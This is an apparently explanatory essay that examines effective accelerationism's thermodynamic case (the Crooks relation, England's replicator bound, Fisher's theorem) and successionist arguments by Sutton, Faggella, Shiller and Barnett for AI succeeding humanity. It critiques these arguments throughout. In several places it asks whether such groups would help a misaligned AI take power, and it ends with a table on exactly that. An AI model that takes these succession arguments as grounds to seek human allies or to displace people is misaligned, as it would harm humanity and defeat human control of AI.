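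## Does thermodynamics favour replacing humans, as effective accelerationists suggest?

Effective accelerationists, unlike GPT-4o's defenders, are loyal to no particular model. The movement's founders justify their call for speed with thermodynamics, the physics of heat and energy, which they believe favours ever more intelligent civilisations that need not remain human. The physics they cite supports much less than their argument requires. If thermodynamics did favour such civilisations, opposing an AI that displaced people might look futile, but that would not settle which side people should take.

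### Beff Jezos and his backers

In May 2022 an anonymous Twitter user called Beff Jezos announced effective accelerationism, or e/acc. He later admitted it was a bit of a "shitpost", according to The New Atlantis' *Tech Strikes Back*. The name is a jab at effective altruism, a movement that tries to do as much good as possible and includes many people who worry about AI. That July, Beff Jezos and bayeslord (2022) published *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets*, which became the movement's main manifesto.

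Forbes revealed in 2023 that Jezos was Guillaume Verdon, a Canadian physicist who had worked on quantum computing at Google. In July 2026 he told Manifold, a podcast hosted by the physicist Steve Hsu, that he picked the pseudonym so people would assume he worked for Amazon. He wrote the manifesto in his last two weeks of holiday before founding Extropic, a company that designs energy-efficient AI chips.

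E/acc soon attracted wealthy supporters. The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen put "e/acc" in his profile and named Jezos and Bayeslord among the "patron saints" of his techno-optimist manifesto, according to DT Next's *The Automation Race*. Garry Tan, who runs the start-up accelerator Y Combinator, also joined the movement.

Some of the movement's ideas come from an older accelerationism. Noys (2025) says in *The Corpse of Accelerationism* that he coined that term, as a critic, for people who hoped to use technology to break through to a postcapitalist future. The philosopher Nick Land, its best-known figure, treated capitalism as a form of intelligence. The e/acc manifesto credits Land with this idea in a footnote, and Verdon still calls himself "Landian" in that sense. Unlike the people Noys described, Verdon does not want to move beyond capitalism.

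The movement is much less visible than it was. *the slow death of the accelerationist*, a forum essay from early 2026, calls it "for the most part, dead" and finds little mention of it on Twitter or popular technology podcasts. This slightly overstates the decline, since Andreessen's firm, a16z, published *Who Controls AI Acceleration?* (April 2026), a debate between Verdon and Vitalik Buterin, the founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum. Verdon told Manifold that his side had won, "at least for now", because it had helped to prevent heavy regulation of AI. One commenter on the forum essay held a similar view and suggested that a philosophy like e/acc would naturally fade once its supporters got what they wanted.

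### From waste heat to the "will of the universe"

*Notes on e/acc principles and tenets* begins its argument with the origin of life. The manifesto uses the physicist Jeremy England's idea of dissipative adaptation, which is that when energy flows through matter, the matter can rearrange itself in ways that capture more of that energy and help the new arrangement survive and multiply. Dissipating energy means turning it from a form that can do work, such as sunlight or petrol, into waste heat. Physicists call the energy that can do work free energy, and dissipating it raises entropy, roughly a measure of disorder.

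The manifesto concludes from this that the universe "exponentially favors" futures in which matter captures more free energy and converts it into entropy. On this view, evolution is a special case of the same principle, because living things do this and make copies of themselves that do it too. Intelligence speeds up the process, because an animal that can spot patterns finds food sooner than one that depends on its species evolving. Consciousness supposedly appears once intelligence is large and complex enough.

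The manifesto then treats companies and states as "meta-organisms" that compete for resources. It argues that markets direct resources to the useful ones, so capitalism is itself a form of intelligence. It also argues that regulators cannot match this intelligence, because they see only part of a chaotic system and rely on models simple enough for people to understand.

Effective accelerationists conclude that people should help this process along, and so follow the "will of the universe" towards larger and smarter civilisations. Since the process does not depend on biology, intelligence may move into machines. They think it will have to if it is to reach the stars.

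This argument moves from physics through biology and economics to ethics. The economic claims have other support, so a mistake in the physics would not refute them. But only the physics could support the claim that the universe itself favours one side.

### The Crooks relation

The manifesto bases dissipative adaptation on a result that the physicist Gavin Crooks published in 1999:

*P*<sub>F</sub>(*W*) / *P*<sub>R</sub>(−*W*) = exp[(*W* − Δ*F*) / *kT*]

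A folded molecule in warm water can be pulled open, and reversing the pull lets it fold up again. Water molecules jostle it, so the pull takes a slightly different amount of work each time. *P*<sub>F</sub>(*W*) is the probability that pulling it open takes work *W*, and *P*<sub>R</sub>(−*W*) is the probability that the reverse process gives back the same amount. Δ*F* is the change in the molecule's free energy, which is the part of the work that could in principle be recovered, so *W* − Δ*F* is the work wasted as heat. *k* is Boltzmann's constant and *T* is the temperature, and their product *kT* is about the energy of one random thermal kick.

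If the pull wastes nothing, the two probabilities are equal. If it wastes 10 *kT*, the forward process is *e*<sup>10</sup>, or about 22,000, times as likely as its reverse. Everyday events waste far more, which is why nobody sees them run backwards. *The predictive power of dissipative adaptation*, a detailed critique of e/acc's physics, gives the example of a billiard shot. For the balls to roll back to where they started, the atoms of the cloth would have to return the heat of friction as a perfectly timed push.

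The exponential in "exponentially favors" presumably comes from this equation. But the equation compares a process with its own reverse, while the e/acc claim depends on a comparison between two different futures. An event can be unlikely even if it would be almost impossible to undo. For example, most libraries never burn down, though such a fire would be practically irreversible.

### England's minimum for a replicator

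England (2013), in *Statistical physics of self-replication*, applied similar reasoning to things that copy themselves. Suppose that each replicator makes copies at a rate *g* and decays at a rate *δ*. A large population then grows as *n*(*t*) = *n*(0)*e*<sup>(*g*−*δ*)*t*</sup>. England's bound is

*β* Δ*q* + Δ*s* ≥ ln(*g*/*δ*)

Here Δ*q* is the average heat that one act of copying releases into the surroundings, and *β* is 1/*kT*, so *β* Δ*q* is the entropy added to the surroundings. Δ*s* is the change in the system's own entropy. Both entropy changes are in units of *k*. In this bound, decay means that the copy turns back into exactly the ingredients it came from.

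In a brief interval *dt*, a replicator copies itself with probability *g dt*, and a new copy reverts to its ingredients with probability *δ dt*. Copying is therefore *g*/*δ* times as likely as its reverse. For this to be possible, copying must produce entropy at least equal to the logarithm of that ratio.

*Statistical Physics of Self-Replication* (England, 2012), a preprint of the same work, applies the idea to an RNA molecule that copies itself in a test tube. The RNA population doubles in about an hour, and RNA has a half-life of about four years, or 35,000 hours. The ratio of growth rate to decay rate, *g*/*δ*, is thus about 35,000, and its natural logarithm is about 10.5. If the molecule's own entropy hardly changes, each copy must release at least 10.5 *kT* of heat. That is about 6.5 kilocalories per mole at body temperature, though England's paper gives 7. The reaction releases about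 10 kilocalories per mole, which is above the minimum.

DNA lasts far longer than RNA, with a half-life of about 30 million years. By the same calculation, copying it at the same speed would take about 16 kilocalories per mole, more than the reaction can supply. England saw this as a reason to think RNA, rather than DNA, was the first molecule to copy itself on the early Earth.

The bound sets the minimum dissipation for a given rate of growth and decay, but dissipating more than the minimum does not in itself speed up growth. At 10 kilocalories per mole, the bound would let the RNA molecule double roughly every 11 seconds. It takes an hour, because its speed depends on the chemistry of joining two pieces of RNA. A second molecule could release ten times as much heat, copy itself no faster and satisfy the bound by a wider margin. Ruelle (2015), in *Biology and nonequilibrium*, says only that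 a replicator that dissipates more has the *potential* to grow faster.

Even this modest result is disputed. Ruelle rederived England's starting relation in a different way and thought it rested on serious physical ideas. Kolchinsky (2024), in *Thermodynamic dissipation does not bound replicator growth and decay rates*, accepts the general framework but argues that the bound does not hold for replicators.

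His objection is that any chemical route can run in both directions. If a replicator can break down into its ingredients by itself, those ingredients can also assemble into a replicator without one to copy. Thermodynamics fixes the balance between assembly and breakdown, and it must be the same as the balance between copying and its reverse. If copying beats its reverse by 1,000 to 1, spontaneous assembly must beat spontaneous breakdown by the same ratio. So if replicators disappear mainly through spontaneous breakdown, they must appear mainly through spontaneous assembly, and hardly at all through copying.

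Real replicators avoid this problem because they decay into something else. RNA usually breaks down by reacting with water, and the fragments differ from its original ingredients. England used that breakdown rate, assuming that true reversal is even slower. Kolchinsky points out that no law guarantees this. When the solution contains plenty of pyrophosphate (a by-product of the copying), reversal can take as little as a minute per RNA unit, while breakdown by water takes about four years.

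The bound is also nearly useless for living cells. *E. coli* bacteria die at a rate of about one in 2,000 per generation, which makes the minimum 7.6 *kT* per division. That is less than a cell gets from a single molecule of ATP, its main energy carrier. England estimates that a dividing bacterium actually dissipates about 330 billion *kT*, more than 40 billion times the minimum. If Kolchinsky is right, the energy a bacterium dissipates has almost nothing to do with how fast it grows and dies.

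### Does the universe favour whatever dissipates most?

England's later work does compare possible futures, and it is the best source for e/acc's claim. It considers a system that receives a steady supply of energy from outside, as the Earth does from the Sun. *The predictive power of dissipative adaptation* finds no mistake in the derivation, but notes that dissipation is only one of four terms that decide which of two states is more likely. The others depend on how close each state is to thermal equilibrium, how easily the system could leave that state, and how much the dissipation varies between the routes to it. More dissipation makes a state more likely if everything else is equal, but a living planet and a dead one differ in almost every other respect.

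The amount of energy dissipated often doesn't depend on whether life or computers are present. Sunlight that falls on bare soil turns into heat. A tree in the same spot uses some of the light to make sugar and burns the sugar later, so the energy still ends up as heat. The Earth as a whole would also absorb sunlight and radiate heat into space without life. Lifeless Mercury is smaller than the Earth but closer to the Sun, so it takes in roughly as much solar energy. A solar-powered data centre and a black car park that absorb the same amount of light produce about the same amount of heat. Nuclear power is different because it releases energy that would otherwise have stayed in the fuel. But life flourished for billions of years before anyone built a reactor, so nuclear power cannot explain why life arose.

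The theory also requires an outside source of energy and somewhere for the waste heat to go. As far as anyone knows, the universe as a whole has neither, so the theory is a poor basis for claiming that the universe has a thermodynamic will.

The manifesto is inconsistent about what the universe favours. It first says that matter turns free energy into entropy, but by the end it says that civilisations turn free energy into "utility". A forest fire turns wood into entropy far faster than a sawmill does, but it is not a more advanced use of trees. Verdon told Manifold that Extropic hoped for 10,000 times more intelligence per watt, and that the ultimate good was a civilisation's total power multiplied by its intelligence per watt. Somebody who valued entropy for its own sake would have no reason to care about intelligence per watt, so Verdon does not really treat dissipation as the goal either.

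### Fisher's theorem

E/acc's case for free markets also borrows from biology, specifically from the fundamental theorem of natural selection, which the British statistician and geneticist Ronald Fisher published in 1930. According to the theorem, the rate at which natural selection raises a population's average fitness at any moment equals the population's additive genetic variance in fitness. Fitness means success in leaving descendants. Additive genetic variance is the part of the variation in fitness that comes from the separate effects of genes, which parents pass on reliably.

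An example shows why variance matters. Suppose that half of a colony of bacteria grows by 1% an hour and the other half by 3%, and that each cell passes on its growth rate. The average growth rate is 2% and the variance is 0.01 squared, or 0.0001. The faster half takes over, so the average starts to rise by 0.01 percentage points an hour. If the two rates were 0% and 4%, the average would still start at 2%, but the variance would be four times as large and the average would rise four times as fast.

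*Notes on e/acc principles and tenets* leaves out the word "genetic" and applies the theorem to "any collection of organisms", in which it includes companies and states. It then infers that societies should keep variance high in everything and let markets select. Each of these additions needs its own argument. Companies copy one another imperfectly and change strategy, so success in business is much less heritable than growth in bacteria. The theorem also covers only the effect of selection, so average fitness can still fall if the environment gets worse, for instance because the fittest organisms pollute it. High fitness means having many descendants, as a computer virus can, but it doesn't imply a good life or a useful product.

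A more serious problem with using the theorem for decisions about advanced AI is that selection improves a population by letting some members fail while others carry on. That can work for start-ups, because thousands can go bankrupt without stopping the next one. But there is only one human civilisation, so if it makes a fatal mistake, there are no others to select from.

### From what happens to what ought to happen

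Even if the science were right and matter did tend towards greater intelligence in machines, it would not follow that anyone should help. David Hume made the general point in the eighteenth century, observing that writers on morals move from what is the case to what ought to be without explaining the step. People often resist natural tendencies. *The predictive power of dissipative adaptation* mentions infant death, which was once extremely common but nobody took as a guide to conduct.

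Santiago Cortés, in *E/acc rising*, quotes an e/acc manifesto's claim that the engine of technocapitalism "cannot be stopped". If that is true, the engine does not need supporters, and its opponents are harmless. If people can stop it, they have to decide whether to do so, and the existence of the tendency does not settle whether they should.

Verdon seems to believe both that people can stop technological progress and that they can't. In an interview on Manifold, he called progress inevitable and said that people lack the power to stop it, but he also warned against "killing AI in the womb" and described a possible future in which a world government stifles technology until an asteroid wipes everyone out. He also believes in "hyperstition", the idea that expecting an outcome helps to bring it about, and he thinks that people who dwell on AI doom are making it more likely. If people's expectations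 can change the outcome, thermodynamics has not already determined it.

Verdon reasonably answers that people can at least avoid causing "unnecessary suffering on the way there". Even if something is inevitable in the long run, people can still influence when and how it comes, as doctors do with death. But this answer relies on suffering as a reason to act, and elsewhere in the interview he dismisses suffering as a standard because it is not objective in physics. The same objection applies to energy capture, since physicists can measure how much energy is captured but not whether capturing more is good.

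Verdon gives a different reason with his slogan "accelerate or die". He argues that people who embrace technology will pass on more of their genes and ideas, while those who hold back will dwindle. This is an appeal to self-interest, much like the line in Way of the Future's manifesto about machines noticing who was friendly to their cause. It works only if the people who accelerate share in the gains, because their genes would disappear too if machines replaced people altogether.

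Calling one side of the argument natural does not help, because thermodynamics produced both sides. The commenter on *the slow death of the accelerationist* points out that everything is part of nature, so e/acc has to explain where supposedly unnatural things like regulators come from.

### E/acc as a bet

An effective accelerationist can concede all of this and drop the physics. What remains is a bet that fast growth and widely shared technology will turn out better than caution and central control. Some supporters already hold it in roughly this form. Turing Church's *Effective accelerationism (e/acc) is good* (2023) backs space travel, AI and light regulation while suggesting that explaining life and consciousness will take new physics. (Its author does, however, keep the will of the universe.)

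The case for growth is that delay does harm that is easy to overlook. AI might help cure diseases, make nuclear fusion practical or deflect an asteroid, and people who die waiting for a cure do not appear in the statistics on AI accidents.

The case for decentralisation is that the greatest danger comes from a large gap in power. On Manifold, Verdon argued that one company or country with far better AI than everyone else could predict and dominate them. A body strong enough to stop AI development everywhere would need to monitor every large collection of chips and every determined person in a basement. It would attract people who want power, and whoever took it over would control everything. He therefore favours open-source models and wants individuals to own their own AI and the computers to run it. He used to want no central control at all, but now thinks that some balance is necessary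 and that some regulation of AI may eventually be justified.

These are serious arguments that don't depend on thermodynamics. Their weakness is the assumption that AI is mainly a tool people use against each other. If many groups own AI systems that do what their owners want, the groups may keep one another in check. But if the systems are misaligned, spreading them widely gives humans no such protection, because nobody controls them. Verdon thinks current systems have little or no interest in preserving themselves, since they start up, do some work and shut down, but he accepts that this could change.

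Hsu suggested a compromise to Verdon in which we allow as much variety as possible but reduce the risk of outcomes that are terrible for humans. Verdon replied that this is impossible because rare disasters and rare breakthroughs have the same source. That is sometimes true, but aviation regulators have made crashes very rare without putting an end to new aircraft, so it is hard to believe that the compromise is always impossible. Buterin seeks such a compromise for AI with his rival position, d/acc. According to a16z crypto's *Vitalik Buterin vs Beff Jezos*, he wants to accelerate more carefully to avoid both concentrated power and loss of control.

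### Does e/acc want humans replaced?

The founders' own words suggest that they are successionists only in the weaker sense that they would permit the replacement of humans but are not asking for it. *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets* says that e/acc has "no particular allegiance to the biological substrate for intelligence and life". It adds that some in the movement, including Jezos, consider themselves post-humanists, and it compares attachment to the human form to the old belief that the Sun goes round the Earth. Others, such as Richard Sutton, Daniel Faggella and reportedly Google's co-founder Larry Page, are more enthusiastic about succession.

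The manifesto also responds to the fear that the successors might be "zombies", intelligent machines with no inner life. It claims that these would lose out to conscious ones, but offers no evidence beyond the same evolutionary reasoning. Bacteria are a possible counterexample, since they are probably not conscious and have thrived for more than three billion years.

The founders later sounded less alarming. According to The New Atlantis, Jezos and Bayeslord repeatedly said they supported work on aligning AI with human welfare, and Bayeslord complained about tweets that claimed otherwise. In 2026 Verdon told Manifold that he wanted a "symbiotic outcome" and was trying to avoid a war between people and machines. He expected some humans to edit their genes, some to merge with machines, and some machines to go their own way, and he was "at peace with all these paths". But he also said, as a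 fact to accept, that humans who stayed as they are would gradually become less fit and die out. When Hsu summed up e/acc's aim as control of energy instead of the happiness of "apes", Verdon agreed, then added that people need not leave their brains behind.

Guillaume Verdon's tweets are a poor guide to what he thinks. He told Manifold that he invented the character Beff Jezos and deliberately took the opposite extreme from people who worried about AI, because Twitter rewarded extremes. The interview is probably closer to his real views, and even there he does not treat the survival of humans in their present form as something to protect.

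Most people who put "e/acc" in their profiles seem to have had simpler aims than replacing humanity, such as fewer rules for their software companies. The New Atlantis describes a mood of "just build" among technologists tired of criticism, many of whom did not work on AI. In an informal Twitter poll, e/acc supporters split about evenly between left and right. *the slow death of the accelerationist* recalls a crowd of start-up founders, venture capitalists and far-right attention-seekers, and the commenter on that essay doubts that many of them followed the thermodynamics.

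Effective accelerationists' dislike of regulation could help a misaligned AI, since they might oppose controls that would also restrain a dangerous system. They would be less likely to support an open bid for power, because Verdon warns against a single AI controlling everything. The AI would probably get more support from them as one more competitor in a free market.

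## Why do some people think AI should succeed humanity?

Many successionists go further than the founders of e/acc and want AI to take humanity's place. Most of them attach conditions, such as that the successors be conscious or that the change happen without force. A misaligned AI would probably not meet these conditions, but the people it asked for help might not realise this.

### From "mind children" to "speciesist"

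The roboticist Hans Moravec made the view appealing in his 1988 book *Mind Children* by describing robots as humanity's children, descended from human minds instead of human genes. He expected them to become as intelligent as people within about fifty years. They would work for humans for a while and then leave to seek their own fortunes, while humanity quietly faded away. Most parents hope their children will outlive them, so the comparison makes succession seem ordinary, even though Moravec's robots, unlike ordinary children, would also replace everyone else's children.

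The philosopher John Danaher defends a gentler version of the idea in *Why we should create artificial offspring*, one that does not require AI to replace humans. He argues that creating artificial offspring could make people's lives more meaningful, partly because human-like lives would continue after they die.

In *The Artilect War* (2005), the AI researcher Hugo de Garis predicted that people would split later this century over whether to build "artilects", machines with godlike intelligence. Cosmists would want to build them, even at the risk of human extinction, and Terrans would go to war to stop them. De Garis expected billions of deaths but still leaned towards the Cosmists, with deep misgivings. In his scenario, humans fight on both sides, and the war begins before any machine has attacked anyone.

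In the best-known quarrel over succession, Google's co-founder Larry Page called his friend Elon Musk a "speciesist" for preferring humans to future digital life. Animal-rights philosophers popularised the word "speciesism" in the 1970s for an unfair preference for one's own species. Page made the remark at Musk's 44th birthday celebration in 2015, according to a Business Insider report that the blogger Scott Alexander quotes in *Should The Future Be Human?* (2024).

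Musk told the story again in April 2026, as a witness in his lawsuit against OpenAI; *Elon Musk accuses Google co-founder of loving robots as much as people* (Roytburg, 2026) covered his first day in court. According to Dawn's *Musk says OpenAI owes its takeoff to his connections*, Musk testified that he had asked what would happen if AI wiped out all humans, and that Page said this would be fine as long as AI survived. Axios' *Musk casts himself as AI's good guy in testimony vs. OpenAI* (2026) describes the story as one Musk often tells.

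This is Musk's account, and it supported his claim that the quarrel was the reason OpenAI exists. The physicist Max Tegmark, who heard the two men argue in 2015, later gave a milder version. He said Page saw digital life as a desirable next step in evolution and expected things to go well if people left digital minds free. Page may have been naive on this account, but he wasn't indifferent to a bad outcome.

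### The Worthy Successor meetings

Daniel Faggella, an AI entrepreneur, is the most active organiser of successionists today. In 2025 he held a symposium called "Worthy Successor" in a $30 million mansion in San Francisco, and about 100 people came. Futurism's *Perchance to Dream* quotes his description of the guests, who he said included founders of AI companies worth between $100 million and $5 billion and "most of the important philosophical thinkers on AGI". (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is roughly AI that can do most mental work as well as people can.) He may have exaggerated the guests' importance, and their attendance doesn't show that they agreed with him. Faggella said he organised the event because people at the big AI companies know that AGI is likely to end humanity but have good reasons not to say so.

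Some of the press coverage makes the movement sound more hostile than it is. Landymore's *Top AI Industry Figures Secretly Hoping AI Will Wipe Out Humankind* discusses a Wall Street Journal essay by David A. Price about what Price calls "cheerful apocalyptics". The headline attributes a secret hope to them, but the article says that some are "pretty okay" with humanity's replacement or destruction. Sigal Samuel's *The people who actually want AI to replace humanity* (Vox, 2026) takes successionists seriously as political opponents and calls for a "new humanism" before they win. It opens with former congressman Brad Carson exclaiming that he wants AI to be a tool for human flourishing.

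A person who is "okay" with human extinction may do nothing to bring it about. Many successionists want a gradual handover that living people would accept. Others care so much about intelligence or happiness in general that they hardly mind whether humans survive. Very few, if any, have publicly promised to help an AI take power against people's will. In *The Memetics of AI Successionism*, Jan Kulveit expects these ideologies to spread because they make a painful prospect easier to bear, but successionists also have arguments that deserve an answer.

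### Sutton's argument from inevitability

Richard Sutton helped to create reinforcement learning, the method of training AI by reward. He has defended succession in public since at least 2023, when the newsletter Import AI (2023) reported on his talk "AI Succession". He set out his argument in four steps in a 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel:

1. No government or organisation can impose a single view of how the world should be run.
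2. Researchers will eventually work out how intelligence works.
3. They won't stop at the human level, so they will reach superintelligence.
4. Over time, the most intelligent beings will gain resources and power.
5. So power will inevitably pass to AI, or to humans whom AI has augmented.

The second and third steps look much more plausible than they did a few years ago. The first is less certain, since governments that agree on little else have cooperated to protect the ozone layer and limit the spread of nuclear weapons. The fourth holds between species. Chimpanzees, for example, now survive only where people let them. It is weaker within our own species, where the cleverest people seldom govern. Power also depends on laws, alliances and inherited wealth, and an AI would start with none of these.

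The conclusion is also milder than it sounds, because if augmented humans end up in charge, their ancestors might reasonably feel that humanity had survived. Scott Alexander doubts that this arrangement would last. For about ten years after the computer Deep Blue beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov, a grandmaster working with a chess program could beat a program playing alone, but today the human adds nothing. Alexander expects the same to happen to mergers of people and AI, perhaps before the technology to attempt one exists.

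Even if all four steps are right, a prediction that something will happen does not show that it is good, and the same objection applies to e/acc's thermodynamics. Patel accepted Sutton's argument but still wanted to know what kind of successors people would get. He pointed out that anyone who expected the next generation to be Nazis would worry about handing them power, even though they would be human descendants. He added that a Russian in the 1900s who was fed up with the tsar would have been wise to ask what sort of revolution it was before joining it.

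Sutton replied that he thinks the world is in a pretty bad state, which makes him more open to change. He also said that most people have never had much say over who controls governments or nuclear weapons, and that humans should not feel entitled to run the future just because they were here first. These are good reasons for modesty, but he didn't answer Patel's question, because a bad situation can get worse, and people with little control over the government can still lose a great deal in a massacre.

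Sutton also has a positive reason for welcoming AI. He divides the history of the universe into four stages, in which dust formed stars, stars made planets, planets gave rise to life, and life is now giving rise to designed beings. Designed minds could understand how they work and then design better ones, whereas animals and plants copy themselves without this understanding. Sutton thinks people can choose to see such minds as offspring and be proud of them. In *The future of AI*, a talk at a mathematics institute in Los Angeles, Sutton (2026) said that people should embrace the move to designed beings "with courage, pride, and a sense of adventure".

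Pride would make sense if the offspring turned out well. Patel suggested that people should therefore try to give AI good values, as parents do with children, even if they can't plan the children's careers. Sutton doubted that there are universal values to teach, but he offered one principle of his own, that change should be voluntary and not imposed on people. The Schwartz Reisman Institute's *What is the future of AI alignment?* describes an event where he similarly said he aimed to find approaches that avoid dominance.

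His fellow speaker there, Blaise Agüera y Arcas, said that there are virtually no cases in history of smarter beings exterminating less smart ones. The dodo and Steller's sea cow are counterexamples. Humans did not hate either species, but sailors ate the sea cows and brought animals to Mauritius that helped drive the dodo extinct. A misaligned AI might do similar damage without wanting to dominate anyone.

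### Faggella's argument from higher value

Faggella wants people to build an AI so powerful and wise that they would gladly let it, instead of humanity, determine the future of life. His reasoning goes roughly like this:

1. Human minds can experience or create only a small part of everything that could be valuable.
2. A conscious AI that kept developing new abilities could reach far more of it.
3. Whoever can bring about the most value should shape the future.
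4. So people should build such an AI and eventually let it take over.

The first step is more plausible than it may seem. A dog can enjoy a walk but not a novel, and there may be goods that people are similarly unable to enjoy.

The usual objection is to the second step, because an AI could be brilliant and still feel nothing. A galaxy full of its copies might then contain no joy, curiosity or love. Scott Alexander contrasts two futures. In one, AIs with recognisable hopes settle the galaxy, argue about politics, make art that people couldn't understand and remember humans fondly. In the other, an AI whose only goal is to make paperclips kills everyone and turns the galaxy into paperclips. It has no conscious experience and does science only when the results help it make more paperclips. Alexander could accept the first future and considers the second a catastrophe. He expects the default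 outcome to fall somewhere between them.

He would want a successor to be conscious, to consist of many distinct individuals instead of one vast mind, and to care about art, science and philosophy for their own sake. He warns that some of these traits may be accidents of human evolution. Music, for instance, may be a by-product of how human brains work. A developer who trained an AI ruthlessly for one goal might train such traits out.

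Faggella can agree with much of this, because he counts only a conscious AI as a worthy successor. But nobody has a reliable test for consciousness in a machine. An AI that has learned from human writing can describe grief or delight fluently whether or not it feels either, so asking it won't show whether it is conscious. Consciousness also wouldn't be enough to make an AI a worthy successor, because a conscious AI might be miserable or enjoy cruelty.

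The third step also needs more support than Faggella gives it. A surgeon might do more good with her neighbour's savings than the neighbour will, but that does not entitle her to take them. Someone's greater ability to create value is a reason to give them resources and perhaps to listen to their advice, but it gives them a right to rule only if everyone else's rights count for little.

### Shiller and Barnett on the moral weight of species

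The philosopher Derek Shiller, in *In Defense of Artificial Replacement*, gives the most careful argument for human extinction. It does not depend on AI having some mysterious higher value. Artificial beings would simply have better lives:

1. People will be able to build artificial minds with every morally relevant quality of human minds, including consciousness.
2. It will be fairly easy to leave out human failings such as ageing, cruelty and desires that nothing can satisfy.
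3. Land, energy and materials are limited, and they would support better lives if people devoted them to artificial beings.
4. When people can greatly improve the lives of future generations at comparatively little cost to themselves, they should, even if this changes who those generations are.
5. Humanity could die out over several generations without much cost to anyone alive.
6. So, once such beings are possible, humanity should arrange its own extinction and leave them the resources.

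Shiller defends the fourth step by starting from a duty most people already accept, not to wreck the future for a small gain today. If a country decides to burn more coal, the policy changes where people work, whom they meet and when they have children, so in a century the country will contain different people. They can't complain that the policy made them worse off, because without it they would never have existed. Most people still think it would be wrong to leave them a ruined climate.

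Shiller argues that if it is wrong to choose a worse future for whoever will exist, it is hard to explain why we would have no reason to choose a better one. He adds that most large policies will both harm and benefit the distant future, so a morality that counted only the harms could forbid policies that were beneficial overall.

Shiller also considers reasons for keeping humans. One is that people could use medicine to improve themselves. He thinks designing good lives from scratch will be easier than repairing human bodies, which did not evolve to be easy to fix and will always need a lot of food and space. Another is that humans make the world richer. He answers that artificial beings could be more varied than humans, and that a small number of people could live on in scattered communities to preserve diversity.

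The argument's second step is the weakest, because it assumes that the alignment problem is fairly easy. Shiller imagines builders who can make their creations caring, wise and emotionally stable. Developers today cannot choose an AI system's character so precisely, and Shiller's conclusion offers no support for a misaligned one. He accepts that sceptics may treat the argument as a reason to reject one of its assumptions.

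He does not defend forcing extinction on living people or ask anyone to commit suicide, and he accepts that people may have a right to go on having natural children. He calls replacement the "good and decent" thing for the species to do but leaves open whether it is a duty.

Matthew Barnett, who co-founded the AI company Mechanize, starts from similar premises but does not want humans to die out. In *A reflection on the posts I have written*, he argues that future AI systems will quite likely be moral patients, meaning beings whose interests matter for their own sake. He thinks it is wrong to discount a mind's interests just because it runs on silicon or came from machine learning, so people who want to treat AI as property need a better reason than that it isn't human.

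Barnett answers the objection that AI may not be conscious by appealing to functionalism, the theory that a mind depends on what its parts do, not what they are made of. If functionalism is right, it is hard to be confident that an AI system as complex as a human brain isn't conscious. But functionalism is disputed, and even if it is right, a complex system may not be organised in the way consciousness requires.

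Barnett says that human extinction would be a devastating tragedy and that he doesn't want an AI to replace him or anyone else by force. But he argues that if AI killed all humans, an AI civilisation might go on and flourish, whereas an asteroid that destroyed all complex life would leave no later civilisation to enjoy anything. He therefore considers extinction by AI terrible, but not infinitely or astronomically so, and he denies that a small reduction in the risk would justify any sacrifice, however large, by people alive today.

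He uses this to argue against pausing AI development, because a pause would delay medical progress. He suggests a ten-year delay could contribute to around a billion early deaths. This looks too high, because roughly 600 million people die in a decade from all causes and AI could not save all of them, but even a tenth as many deaths would be an enormous loss.

One commenter replied that a pause would make sense even if AI interests count as much as human ones, because it would give people time to make AI systems more cooperative. The commenter also saw a good reason to make them kind to humans in particular, since people already exist and have plans, and killing them seems worse than failing to create someone new. Barnett answered that the extra time might be used badly and that enforcing a pause would require a great deal of surveillance and coercion. These practical objections don't rebut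 the commenter's moral point, and Barnett seems to accept most of it.

People can believe that AI minds matter enormously and still work hard to keep AI under control. One belief that successionists rely on is that most of the expected value in the future comes from the experiences of digital minds or other nonbiological beings. A commenter on Barnett's essay reported that about 22% of respondents to the EA Survey, a questionnaire for effective altruists, agreed with this and 47% disagreed. Among those who considered AI risk a top priority, 37% agreed and 30% disagreed.

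### Is it a prejudice to side with humans?

Scott Alexander imagines that scientists detect an alien fleet coming to kill everyone and take the Earth's resources. The aliens are more advanced than humans and presumably have hopes and dreams of their own. Alexander bets that even Larry Page would want humanity to fight back. He compares the charge of speciesism to calling Native Americans racist for not wanting English colonists to wipe them out. In his view, the aliens' violation of basic rights to life, liberty and property is what matters, and it would make them less superior than they thought.

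That deals only with violent successors. The British philosopher Bernard Williams considered a harder case in "The Human Prejudice", an essay published in 2006, three years after his death. His aliens are benevolent, fair-minded and far-sighted. They study humans and conclude, perhaps correctly, that the world would be better if they took charge or even removed humans from it. Some people might weigh the aliens' case impartially and decide to help them. Williams thought the right question to ask these people was "Which side are you on?"

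He denied that the universe has a point of view from which humans, or anything else, could be important. This would also undermine Sutton's appeal to that point of view. In his view, people judge value using concerns that humans have developed, so "she's a human being" can be a reason to help someone without any argument that humans have special abilities.

The philosopher Peter Singer objected that people also ask "which side are you on?" in wars and ethnic conflicts, often to make doubters look like traitors. White supremacists also appeal to loyalty to their own kind. If loyalty to a race is worthless, defenders of humanity have to explain why loyalty to the species is different.

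Partiality has limits. Parents may save their own child from a fire before a stranger's, but they may not steal the stranger's medicine to cure their child's cold. Similarly, loyalty to humans could justify refusing to hand the planet over to a conscious AI, but not torturing one for fun. A person can therefore accept that an AI's interests matter as much as a human's and still take the human side when the AI tries to seize power. Racists usually go much further, by denying other people rights that they claim for themselves.

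The philosopher Émile Torres thinks human extinction is bad only because the process of going extinct involves suffering and early deaths. On this view, being extinct is not bad in itself, so there would be nothing bad about extinction if everyone freely decided not to have children. Other philosophers think the end of humanity would be a further loss, because human art, science and future happiness would end too. Pro-extinctionists believe the world would be better without people, but almost everyone in this debate, including most pro-extinctionists, condemns killing people to bring about extinction.

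Torres also warns that people who say they oppose human extinction may mean different things by it. Some philosophers count any descendant with at least our moral status as "human", even a machine. They could promise to prevent human extinction while accepting the disappearance of *Homo sapiens*.

Consent is a problem even for those who want a gentle handover. Voluntary extinction would need nearly everyone's agreement, and many people will always want children and grandchildren. A majority vote wouldn't be enough, because those who voted against extinction would not have consented. If successionists respect these refusals, as Shiller suggests they should, some humans will remain and share the planet with their successors, which looks more like coexistence than replacement.

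### Would a successionist help a misaligned AI?

If they stuck to their own criteria, most successionists would refuse to help a misaligned AI whose aims could be almost anything.

| Who | Main condition for accepting AI successors | Does it rule out an arbitrary misaligned AI? |
|---|---|---|
| Sutton | Change should be voluntary | Yes, if the AI takes power by force |
| Faggella | The AI must be conscious and able to create far more value than humans | Yes, unless it happens to qualify |
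| Shiller | Better lives for the successors, little cost to living people and no force | Yes |
| Barnett | No forced replacement and no violence by humans or AI | Yes, if the AI is violent |
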